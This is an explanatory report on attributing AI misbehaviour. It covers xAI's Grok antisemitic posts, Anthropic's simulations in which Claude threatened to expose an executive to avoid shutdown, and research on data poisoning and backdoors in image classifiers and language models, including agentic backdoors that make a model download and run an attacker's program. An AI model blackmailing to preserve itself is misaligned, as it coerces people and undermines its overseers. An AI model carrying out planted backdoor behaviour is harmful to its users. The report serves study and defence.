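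The company's explanation changed over the next few days. On Tuesday, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it was training for truth-seeking and could quickly update the model. On Wednesday Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On Saturday xAI issued an apology, reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as "independent of the underlying language model". It said that for 16 hours old code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

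xAI also named three lines of instructions, in a post that Willison (2025) copied out. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said it had identified the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. In its account, the instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in a thread.

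This explanation of how the behaviour arose is much better than the one Microsoft gave for Tay, because it includes a mechanism and a way to test it. It fits the Hitler reply well, since that reply appeared under a far-right post. The remark about the surname is harder to explain because, according to NPR, it came before Torba joined in, though earlier posts in the thread may already have been hostile.

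The dates don't quite fit xAI's explanation either. According to NPR, xAI added the "politically incorrect" instruction at the weekend and removed it on Tuesday, so it was in force for longer than the 16 hours xAI gave. It is also not one of the three lines that xAI later blamed. There seem to have been two changes, and xAI's explanation doesn't make clear how much the weekend one contributed.

Posts on X could have affected Grok through its training as well as through the thread it was answering. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models start from unfiltered online text and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part. A model told to match a user's tone can only produce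 a neo-Nazi tone if it has learned what one sounds like. But Grok could have learned this from sources other than X, because news stories and blogs also quote neo-Nazi posts.

The ablations cannot show whether the training text also mattered. If the posts stopped when xAI removed the lines, the lines were necessary, but a particular kind of training text may have been necessary too. Checking would take two models, one trained with posts from X and one without, each run with and without the three lines. If both models praised Hitler when given the lines, the X data made little difference. If only the model trained on X posts did, the behaviour needed both the lines and the X data, and calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model" would be misleading. Outsiders could not run this test because they had neither a version of Grok trained without X posts nor the code that had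 fed it posts on 8 July.

The Decoder quoted a Grok reply saying that Musk's recent tweaks had "dialed down the woke filters". This adds little, because chatbots are unreliable about the causes of their own answers. In June, Musk had asked X users for politically incorrect facts to train Grok on, and received falsehoods about vaccines and Michelle Obama. That adds little too, because nothing public shows that those replies had reached the model by July, and if they had, they would be data the developer had asked for.

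None of this shows any sign of a data attack. Neo-Nazi accounts did deliberately provoke this behaviour, but they did so through the posts Grok was answering, and xAI's own instructions made it so easy to provoke.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the incident, and that model also called itself MechaHitler when users asked for its surname. The company gave a different cause this time. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and found the meme about its predecessor, as MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported. The same words had therefore come by two routes within days, and publicity about the first failure supplied the text for the second, as it had with the glue on pizza.

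### Claude and stories about evil AI

In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which AI models from several developers worked as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model reads emails showing that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

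In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, Leistner (2026) summarised this as fictional stories online.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind the statement, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) make a broader and more careful claim. They consider three explanations: training for good conduct might have rewarded blackmail by accident, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from pretraining. They hold the gap largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test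 the model was using tools and acting on its own.

Several experiments support this. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, describes a small-scale experiment that repeated the safety part of post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and soon levelled off. If that training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and played an AI character from its pretraining, and that safety training had affected this character less than it had affected "Claude".

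In the third experiment, the team generated stories about AIs that behave according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should act. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories before ordinary chat training. Misconduct fell substantially, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set that also included documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

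None of these experiments removed hostile portrayals of AI from pretraining. The critical essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* discusses this gap and offers two other explanations that fit the results ("hyperstition" is the idea that writing about something helps to bring it about). Claude may have drawn on stories of blackmail between humans, casting itself as the employee about to lose his job, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on enough stories about virtuous AIs could have overcome either tendency.

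The first alternative is hard to dismiss. The name test shows that safety training was tied to the character of Claude, but the model could have learned the underlying character from office thrillers as easily as from *The Terminator*. The scenario itself nearly supplies a blackmail plot. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

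The evidence against the second alternative is weaker than it looks. The small-scale repeat concentrated on safety data, and the later reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness. Neither reproduced the large-scale training in coding and other skills that might have caused the side effect.

A successful fix is also weak evidence of what caused a fault. Training on three million tokens of chats in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma nearly eliminated the misconduct, although those chats have nothing to do with robots in fiction. One reader of the essay replied, fairly, that finding the cause and the best fix are separate problems, and that the stories show that pretraining-style text can affect behaviour even after further training. This is evidence that pretraining is a source of the misconduct, but it doesn't identify which part of the pretraining text is responsible.

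### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the kind of experiment that was missing, on much smaller models. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-human beings, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

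The test had 4,174 questions, each a short scenario in which an AI assistant has a good and a bad option. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's values instead of the developer's. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question, and none for the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, questions with matching documents | Bad option chosen, other questions |
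|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model gives the most direct evidence for Anthropic's idea. Trained without most discussion of AI, it chose the bad option much less often, even on questions that had no matching documents. But the blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral and friendly discussion of AI, so the drop shows that text about AI matters but not that the hostile part caused the bad choices. The filtered model also still chose the bad option in 31% of cases on the first set, so text about AI was not the only source.

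Adding hostile text had surprisingly little effect. The rise from 45% to 51% appeared only on questions the synthetic documents were written to match, and results on the other questions did not change. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 51% does not show a general preference for the bad option. The good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to the other questions. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, which a model trained without any discussion of AI would never see.

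The team then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model given good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model that had seen extra hostile text now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But some versions given the hostile documents only near the end of base training stayed worse after post-training, so the timing of the exposure matters as well as the amount.

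These results apply only loosely to Claude. Choosing between two written options is much easier than reading a company's emails and deciding to blackmail someone, and Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests like that. A run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so they trained each version only once, and chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller gaps. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use.

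Even if hostile text did cause the blackmail, this would count as an effect of the corpus's composition, not a data attack, because novelists and safety researchers wrote the text for people to read.

### What only the developer could check

| | Evidence outsiders lacked | What the developer published | Why the explanation suited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay | Complete logs and the program itself | That an attack had exploited a weakness, but not how | It made the company the target of wrongdoing |
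| xAI on Grok | The code as it ran on 8 July, the model and its training data | Three lines of instructions, without the test results | It cleared the underlying model in the week of a new release |
| Anthropic on Claude | The pretraining data and unreleased models | Methods and results of many experiments, none of which removed hostile text | Other people had written the text, and the company had a remedy |

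A convenient explanation can still be true. xAI's was embarrassing because the company had written the offending lines, and Lee admitted a critical oversight at Microsoft. Anthropic's researchers said their own safety training had been inadequate, but their sentence about evil AI was repeated more widely than that admission. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quoted the sentence and concluded that the social return to a positive world view had never been higher. On that view, a commercial product's behaviour depends partly on what the public writes. The hyperstition essay objects that this puts pressure on critics to keep quiet, and that a company which trains a model on such stories is responsible for the result. The second point holds whatever the cause turns out to be, because Anthropic, not the novelists, chose Claude's training data.

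xAI blamed the instructions, so it did not have to retrain Grok or explain why it had trained the model on posts from X. The company's two earlier explanations that year also involved instructions. In February, an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI for a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. All three explanations may be correct, since a single sentence can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour, but none required xAI to discuss its training data.

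Developers could make their accounts easier to check without releasing everything. Microsoft could have published dated examples of a phrase passing from one user's messages into replies to another. xAI could have released Grok's answers to the same threads with and without each of the three lines. Anthropic could train one small model on its full corpus and another on the same corpus with only the hostile portrayals of AI removed, then give both the same post-training and compare their behaviour.

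## A planted trigger in an image dataset, and why it looks like a natural feature

Even a developer with full access to the training data may not be able to tell an attack from ordinary content. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Some are small enough that researchers can plant an attack themselves and train thousands of copies to see the attack's effects.

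The standard experiment uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, horses and cats. The attacker adds a small red square to about 1% of the 50,000 training pictures and changes their labels to "plane". A model trained on this altered data classifies ordinary pictures about as well as one trained on the original data. But when someone adds the square to a picture of a horse, the model classifies it as a plane.

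Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ran several attacks of this kind. In one, they altered and relabelled 1.5% of the pictures. The model then classified 86.6% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 19.9% of the same pictures with the trigger added.

Most defences treat the altered pictures as outliers and try to find and remove them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this can't work in general, because a planted trigger doesn't have to be an outlier.

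### The argument

In this argument, the defender has a set of labelled pictures. She can study them and train models on them, but she did not see where they came from.

Statisticians have good methods for finding planted data when they know what clean data looks like. If heights in a population follow a bell curve, a cluster of people at 2.6 metres is suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. An image dataset may contain many odd patterns that happen to correlate with a particular label, and the defender doesn't know which ones to expect.

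A trigger is a feature in the same sense as any other. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a function that returns 1 if a picture contains something and 0 if it does not. "Contains cat ears" and "contains a red square" both fit this definition, which does not distinguish planted features from natural ones.

They support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. In the other, they did not change the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and many of its pictures contain a small yellow ball. Adding a small yellow circle to a picture from another class was enough to make the model classify it as "tennis ball".

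The tennis ball is the less convincing example, because a classifier should associate yellow balls with the label "tennis ball". The error is that a plain circle outweighs everything else in the picture. The hats are more convincing, because cat photographs collected from the web could easily include cats in hats.

A detector that uses only the dataset must therefore rely on an assumption about ordinary pictures or about attackers. Without one, there is no basis for flagging the hats but not the whiskers.

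### Two histories of one dataset

Khaddaj and colleagues rely on examples for this claim, but a formal version is short. Let *D* be the distribution that honest labelled pictures come from, and let τ be the attacker's alteration, such as adding a square and changing the label. If the attacker alters each picture with probability α, the training data follows the mixture

*D*′ = (1 − α)*D* + ατ(*D*),

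where τ(*D*) is the distribution of altered pictures. If the defender knows nothing about honest data, then *D*′ could itself be the honest distribution, in a world where a share α of pictures simply look like that. For every possible dataset *S*,

P(*S* | attack on *D*) = P(*S* | no attack, honest data from *D*′).

A test that uses only *S* must therefore report an attack equally often whether or not the data was attacked. If it catches the attack 95% of the time, it also gives a false alarm 95% of the time when there was no attack. Seeing the dataset also doesn't change the odds between these two explanations, so a defender who thought the attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance before looking should still think so afterwards.

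Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pictures of planes, and 500 of them have a small red square in the corner. An attacker may have gained access to the collection and added the squares, or the squares may be the logo of a photo agency that specialises in aircraft. Only the first case would be a data attack, even though the files could be identical in both. A model trained on them would learn the same link between squares and planes, and deleting the 500 pictures from the dataset would have the same effect.

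The labels in this example are all correct. In the standard experiment, a horse labelled "plane" would expose the attack to anyone who looked, although a labelling error could produce the same mismatch. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* describes how an attacker can avoid this clue by changing each picture slightly so that it is harder to classify, while keeping its label plausible to a person. This makes the model more likely to rely on the trigger. Correct labels seem to weaken an attack. When Khaddaj and colleagues used such a method on 1.5% of the pictures, the trigger lowered accuracy only to 75.6%.

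### What earlier defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues went through four families of existing defences and found an assumption behind each.

| Assumption | Use in the defence | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures look different inside the model | Search the model's internal representations for outliers | An attacker who knows this and makes the pictures blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | Search for a pattern of that form that changes predictions | A hat |
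| Altered pictures do not help the model with clean ones | Remove examples that fail to help | Altered pictures with correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Limit the effect that any few examples can have | Genuine features that are rare but important |

These assumptions are sensible for many attacks. The fourth allows a guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed, although that size has to be small for the model to stay accurate. But when one of these defences finds nothing, the defender learns only that the dataset probably contains no attack of the kind that defence is designed to detect.

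### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example helps. Let *g*(*k*) be the average output of models on pictures with the feature when exactly *k* other pictures with it were in the training set. The output here is a margin, roughly how far the model prefers the given label to its closest rival. The feature's strength at *k* is then

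*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because one more photograph of it helps a lot with that breed. Sky is a weak feature, since one more photograph with some sky in it makes little difference. If the trigger appears in *p* pictures, the assumption is that, at a chosen fraction of *p*, the trigger is stronger by at least δ than every other feature that appears in *p* pictures.

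The case for this rests on what an attack has to achieve. A model that has never seen the trigger should not respond to it, so *g*(0) is low. A successful attack must make *g*(*p*) high, so the output has to rise somewhere in between. Suppose the margin goes from −4 to 6 over 500 altered pictures. The average rise is 0.02 per picture, so at least one step must be at least 0.02. However, the whole rise might happen within the first 100 pictures, and a defender who measured strength at 250 would find none. The argument also doesn't rule out a natural feature with even larger steps.

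The team used datamodels to measure strength without knowing what the trigger is. A datamodel is a formula that predicts how a newly trained model would treat one picture, given a list of the pictures in that model's training set. Every training picture has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of those on the list. The team estimated the weights by training 100,000 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recording how every model treated every picture.

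If a picture of a horse has a red square added and is labelled "plane", ordinary pictures of planes do little to help a model give it that label. Other pictures with the square help a great deal, so they have large weights in the horse picture's datamodel. The same is true of every altered picture, so in a table of these weights with a row and a column for each training picture, the altered pictures form a block of unusually large values.

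The detection method looks for that block. For any group of pictures, it takes the average weight that members give one another and subtracts the average weight they give to everything else. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the altered pictures are the group of size *p* with the highest result, provided that

δ > 2*pC* · √ε · ⁴√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training pictures, ε is a bound on the datamodels' average squared error and *C* is a constant. In other words, the trigger must be stronger than its rivals by a margin that grows with the errors in the datamodels.

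Finding the exact best group takes too long, so the team used a search that starts with a random group and swaps pictures in and out while the result improves. They ran it 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. They gave high scores to pictures that kept appearing in the final groups, then usually removed the highest-scoring 10% and trained a new model on the rest.

The table shows accuracy on test pictures with the trigger added, for each of eight attacks. The rival method, ISPL, did best among the earlier defences. It relies on the assumption that training on altered pictures doesn't help a model classify clean ones.

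| Attack | Share altered | No defence | ISPL | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 1.5% | 19.9 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Labels changed | 5% | 12.9 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Labels changed, another version | 1.5% | 49.6 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Labels changed, another version | 5% | 10.7 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Labels correct, pictures made harder | 1.5% | 75.6 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Labels correct, pictures made harder | 5% | 41.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
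| Labels correct, trigger only | 5% | 71.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Labels correct, trigger only | 10% | 52.1 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The datamodel method worked against all eight. ISPL did slightly better in six but much worse in the last row. The altered pictures there had correct labels, so they were useful to the model and ISPL's assumption failed, as the argument implies.

The scores are much weaker evidence about individual pictures. If an attacker has altered 1.5% of CIFAR-10, or 750 pictures, removing the top 10% discards 5,000 pictures, of which at least 4,250 are unaltered. That loss is acceptable when the aim is a safe model, since accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 points across the eight attacks, but a high score would be a terrible basis for accusing whoever supplied the picture. The method would also flag 10% of the pictures in a dataset that nobody had altered.

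The assumption initially failed for one attack. When the team relabelled 5% of the pictures, a random half of the data still contained about 1,250 triggers, and adding more made no difference to the model, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Altered pictures had a higher strength estimate than clean ones in 61% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised this to 99%. But the team could see that something was wrong only because they knew which pictures they had altered. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes and decide which result to believe.

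An attacker might also choose a trigger that is effective without being the strongest feature. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses simple classifiers mathematically and finds that a stronger trigger in the training data can help the defender, so attackers don't always benefit from making one as strong as possible. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence ought to find it first. This makes sense if the goal is a safe model, but it doesn't help with attribution, because the method would then be reporting a natural feature.

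### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural triggers are common. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 normally trained models, downloaded from trusted sources, for patterns that redirect most inputs to a chosen class without changing what a person would see in them. The patterns could be no larger than the triggers in known attacks. The researchers found 315 such patterns, with at least one in every model.

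A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard ImageNet classifier assign 94% of the 50,000 test images to one class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. Some other findings are less impressive. For example, one type of trigger replaces half the picture with part of another. It succeeded almost every time, but one would expect that even with a model that works well.

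The training data seems to be the main cause of this weakness. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random 80% samples of one dataset and searched each for a trigger. All three triggers were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two models 81% to 96% of the time. Changing the training settings usually weakened a trigger without removing it. The type of model also matters, since triggers found on a conventional image network rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer design. These tests link the weakness to the dataset as a whole but don't identify the pictures responsible.

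Finding such a trigger takes a deliberate search with access to the model, and that search might create the weakness by exploiting the model's quirks. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) started from the data instead. The researchers looked for patterns in ImageNet strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. Adding the remaining patterns to pictures changed predictions in the expected direction, and the effect carried over to models of different designs. The effects were also more targeted than those of general damage to the picture. This is good evidence that an unpoisoned dataset can supply triggers, although a pattern that shifts predictions may not control them as fully as a planted square does.

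Everyday objects can also be triggers. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* describes a way to search collections such as ImageNet for objects that already appear together and could be used this way. An attacker still has to relabel the pictures but doesn't need to alter them, so an investigator looking for doctored photographs would find none.

Ordinary data can also change what a planted trigger does. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers trained a model to recognise ten people and planted sunglasses as a trigger. Of 15 new pairs of sunglasses, only one ever activated the planted behaviour. This was because three of the ten people wore ordinary glasses in the clean photographs, which had apparently taught the model to distinguish between different kinds of eyewear. When the researchers removed those three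 people and retrained the model with the same attack, all 15 pairs activated the behaviour every time.

### Clues that attackers leave

There is evidence that real attackers do not imitate natural features perfectly. ISPL defeated most of the attacks in the table because those attacks fitted its assumption, and planted triggers often behave differently from natural ones. A defence called STRIP lays other pictures over an incoming picture and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it usually does when the picture contains a planted trigger. When Tao and colleagues tried STRIP on natural patches that worked for all classes, it protected only 4 of 20 models. They attribute this to natural triggers resembling the ordinary features in the overlaid pictures and getting lost among them.

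So a trigger that stands out from everything else in a dataset is some evidence of planting. Blending in is much weaker evidence that a trigger is natural, because a planted trigger would also blend in if the attacker chose hats. Natural triggers can also cause false alarms. *EX-RAY* (Tao and colleagues, 2021), which tried to separate planted backdoors from natural features, found that natural features led scanners to report many clean models as attacked.

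Records from outside the dataset are better evidence, and the formal argument doesn't apply to them, because it covers only tests that use the dataset alone. In the case of the red squares, an investigator would use the pixels only to choose which pictures to investigate. She could then ask the photo agency about its logo, look for older copies of the same photographs and check who uploaded them. Suppose the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before she checked, and the upload records are 50 times as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't. The chance is now about 5%. If she then finds a payment for stamping the pictures, and this evidence is independent of the upload records and 1,000 times as likely if there was an attack, the chance rises to about 98%.

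The US intelligence research agency IARPA reached a similar practical conclusion after a programme that lasted several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), advises organisations to check where their data and models come from, alongside testing and monitoring. The report uses "Trojan" for a backdoor deliberately put in a model. It also describes "natural Trojans", such as a model that relies on grass to recognise cows, and says that these blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

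Records about the data can still miss an attack by whoever trains the model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that for a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that leaves the model statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, even to someone who can read every weight. This differs from data poisoning because the training pictures may be clean. An earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), points out that using such a backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone can exploit a natural weakness. Evidence that someone holds a key would therefore point to the trainer, but an outsider can't get that evidence by studying the model.

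### What carries over to text

The formal argument also holds if *S* is a set of documents. The retired plumber and the contractor in Eastmere, whose pages contain the same sentence about lead, are in the same position as the photo agency and the attacker. Text classifiers have natural triggers too. Tao and colleagues found that adding the word "tomatoes" could make a normally trained classifier misjudge 90% of film reviews, perhaps because it had learned from the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Accidental triggers also occur in the much larger language models behind chatbots.

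Some attacks on text may still be detectable. The argument applies when a defender knows nothing about honest data, but people know a good deal about honest writing. They would not expect hundreds of unrelated websites to follow the same random string with gibberish. That assumption is reasonable, but it is much less useful for detecting a false claim in plain English. The image experiments also don't show how many documents an attacker would need.

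The strongest-feature assumption looks much less plausible for text, because web pages are full of strong natural pairings. A model that reads "Lorem ipsum" will continue with "dolor sit amet", because many page templates contain that filler. A search for the strongest features in a web corpus would probably turn up filler, licences and cookie notices long before a rumour about tap water. A campaign also may not use a trigger at all. To make a chatbot say that Eastmere's water is unsafe whenever anyone asks, it can repeat the claim in many different wordings, none of which is an especially strong feature.

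Cost is another obstacle, because nobody could afford to train 100,000 large language models for each attack. The team could train that many image models because each was tiny and learned from at most 25,000 small pictures.

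## Planted documents and accidental triggers in language models

About 250 planted documents can be enough to give a language model a backdoor, and in experiments that number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic amount of text.

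The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random, in which gibberish followed a trigger. To test whether the trigger made a model write gibberish, the team measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

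Together the 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or fewer than two tokens in a million, for the largest one. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, the documents would make up about one token in 14 million, although the study didn't test a corpus that large.

The "near-constant" number of planted documents is also imprecise. The team tried only three quantities, so the true minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without anyone noticing. Still, the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold over the same range.

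Souly and colleagues did not establish whether subtler behaviours than gibberish need more planted documents. In a smaller experiment, they trained an existing model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. They also put the documents straight into the training data, so their results do not show whether planted web pages would get through a crawl and its filters.

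A developer therefore can't dismiss a suspected attack just because the suspicious pages are a tiny part of the corpus, but finding a few hundred such pages doesn't prove that they changed the model.

### What survives post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether planted behaviours remain after a model is trained to be an assistant. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full corpus from which they sampled. They planted four behaviours, using 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for each, and then gave the models ordinary training in helpfulness and safety.

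| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating a prompt that may be private | Yes | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived |

The third trigger did change the model's output, often making it incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complicated as answering a dangerous question coherently.

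The fourth behaviour is the closest to the Eastmere rumour, because it affects anyone who asks about the subject. But the team tested smaller amounts of planted text only for gibberish, which survived at 0.001%. The figure of 250 documents from one experiment doesn't show how many it would take to plant a false belief in another.

Later results conflict on whether larger models retain planted behaviour better. Graf and colleagues planted preferences through simulated public comments. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

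Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a different behaviour. They trained models that operate a computer by typing commands, and planted documents, only in the pretraining data, intended to make the models download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The models then went through clean post-training that included reinforcement learning.

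The table shows how often a model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The content of post-training data may explain the difference from Graf's result. Instruction tuning includes many questions and balanced answers, which could weaken a general preference. It is unlikely to include the attacker's trigger, so it probably doesn't directly contradict the planted rule. Neither study tested this explanation, and both used small models.

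At 0.1%, the planted text in this experiment amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 planted documents, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. This effect was much weaker than in the earlier study, where a tenth as many documents reliably produced gibberish, but here the behaviour also had to survive post-training.

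Hu and colleagues also tested models trained without the planted documents, a comparison that attribution requires. These models never issued the command, even when the trigger was present. The command points to a particular web address, which somebody must have registered. If a deployed agent behaved like this, coincidence would be a poor explanation, and the address would give an investigator a good place to start looking for the person responsible.

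Searching the corpus might help less. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that appeared in none of the planted documents, so searching for one of those paths would find nothing. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts even though neither appeared anywhere in the training text.

### Does repetition alone create a trigger?

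Many innocent phrases occur in at least 250 documents. In Olmo 3's final pretraining mix, a phrase that appears in only one of every 12.6 million web documents reaches that number. If repetition alone were enough to create a backdoor, every large model would have many accidental ones.

The text that usually follows the phrase matters more. Suppose a faulty web template puts gibberish after the words "Eastmere Water Board" on 250 pages. If the words also appear on 9,750 normal pages, a model that has learned these patterns well should give gibberish a probability of about 2.5% after the phrase. If they appear only on the faulty pages, the probability should be almost 100%. In general, when a phrase occurs in *n* documents and the odd response follows in *k* of them, the learned probability should be near *k*/*n*. This is a simplification, since a model also uses the surrounding text, but it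 shows why an attacker would prefer an unused string to a common phrase.

A fine-tuning experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) separates repetition from pairing more directly. It trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of that model that had instructions to answer only in German. Every request for these lists came from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but such text can pass on traits of the model that wrote it. The trained model never answered in German.

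The team then added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model, written for users with other names or no name. With these lists added, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name. Some of those other names had also appeared in training, so repetition alone did not make them triggers. When the team removed "Michael" from the 5,000 lists, the effect disappeared.

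Consistent pairing was not enough by itself either. With twenty times as many Michael examples and no others for comparison, German appeared in at most 4% of answers. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when the name and the task always occur together, a model can't tell which one the German belongs with, and that ordinary examples of the same task let it tell. Those examples aren't always necessary, since a different model learned to answer in German without them in one larger run.

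The same thing happened without hidden traces in number lists. The team trained a model on 600 requests from a user named Michael for the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9%. The effect still required a minimum number of examples with obsolete names. For a second model, cutting these from 600 to 100 reduced the rate from 77.3% to 7.7%.

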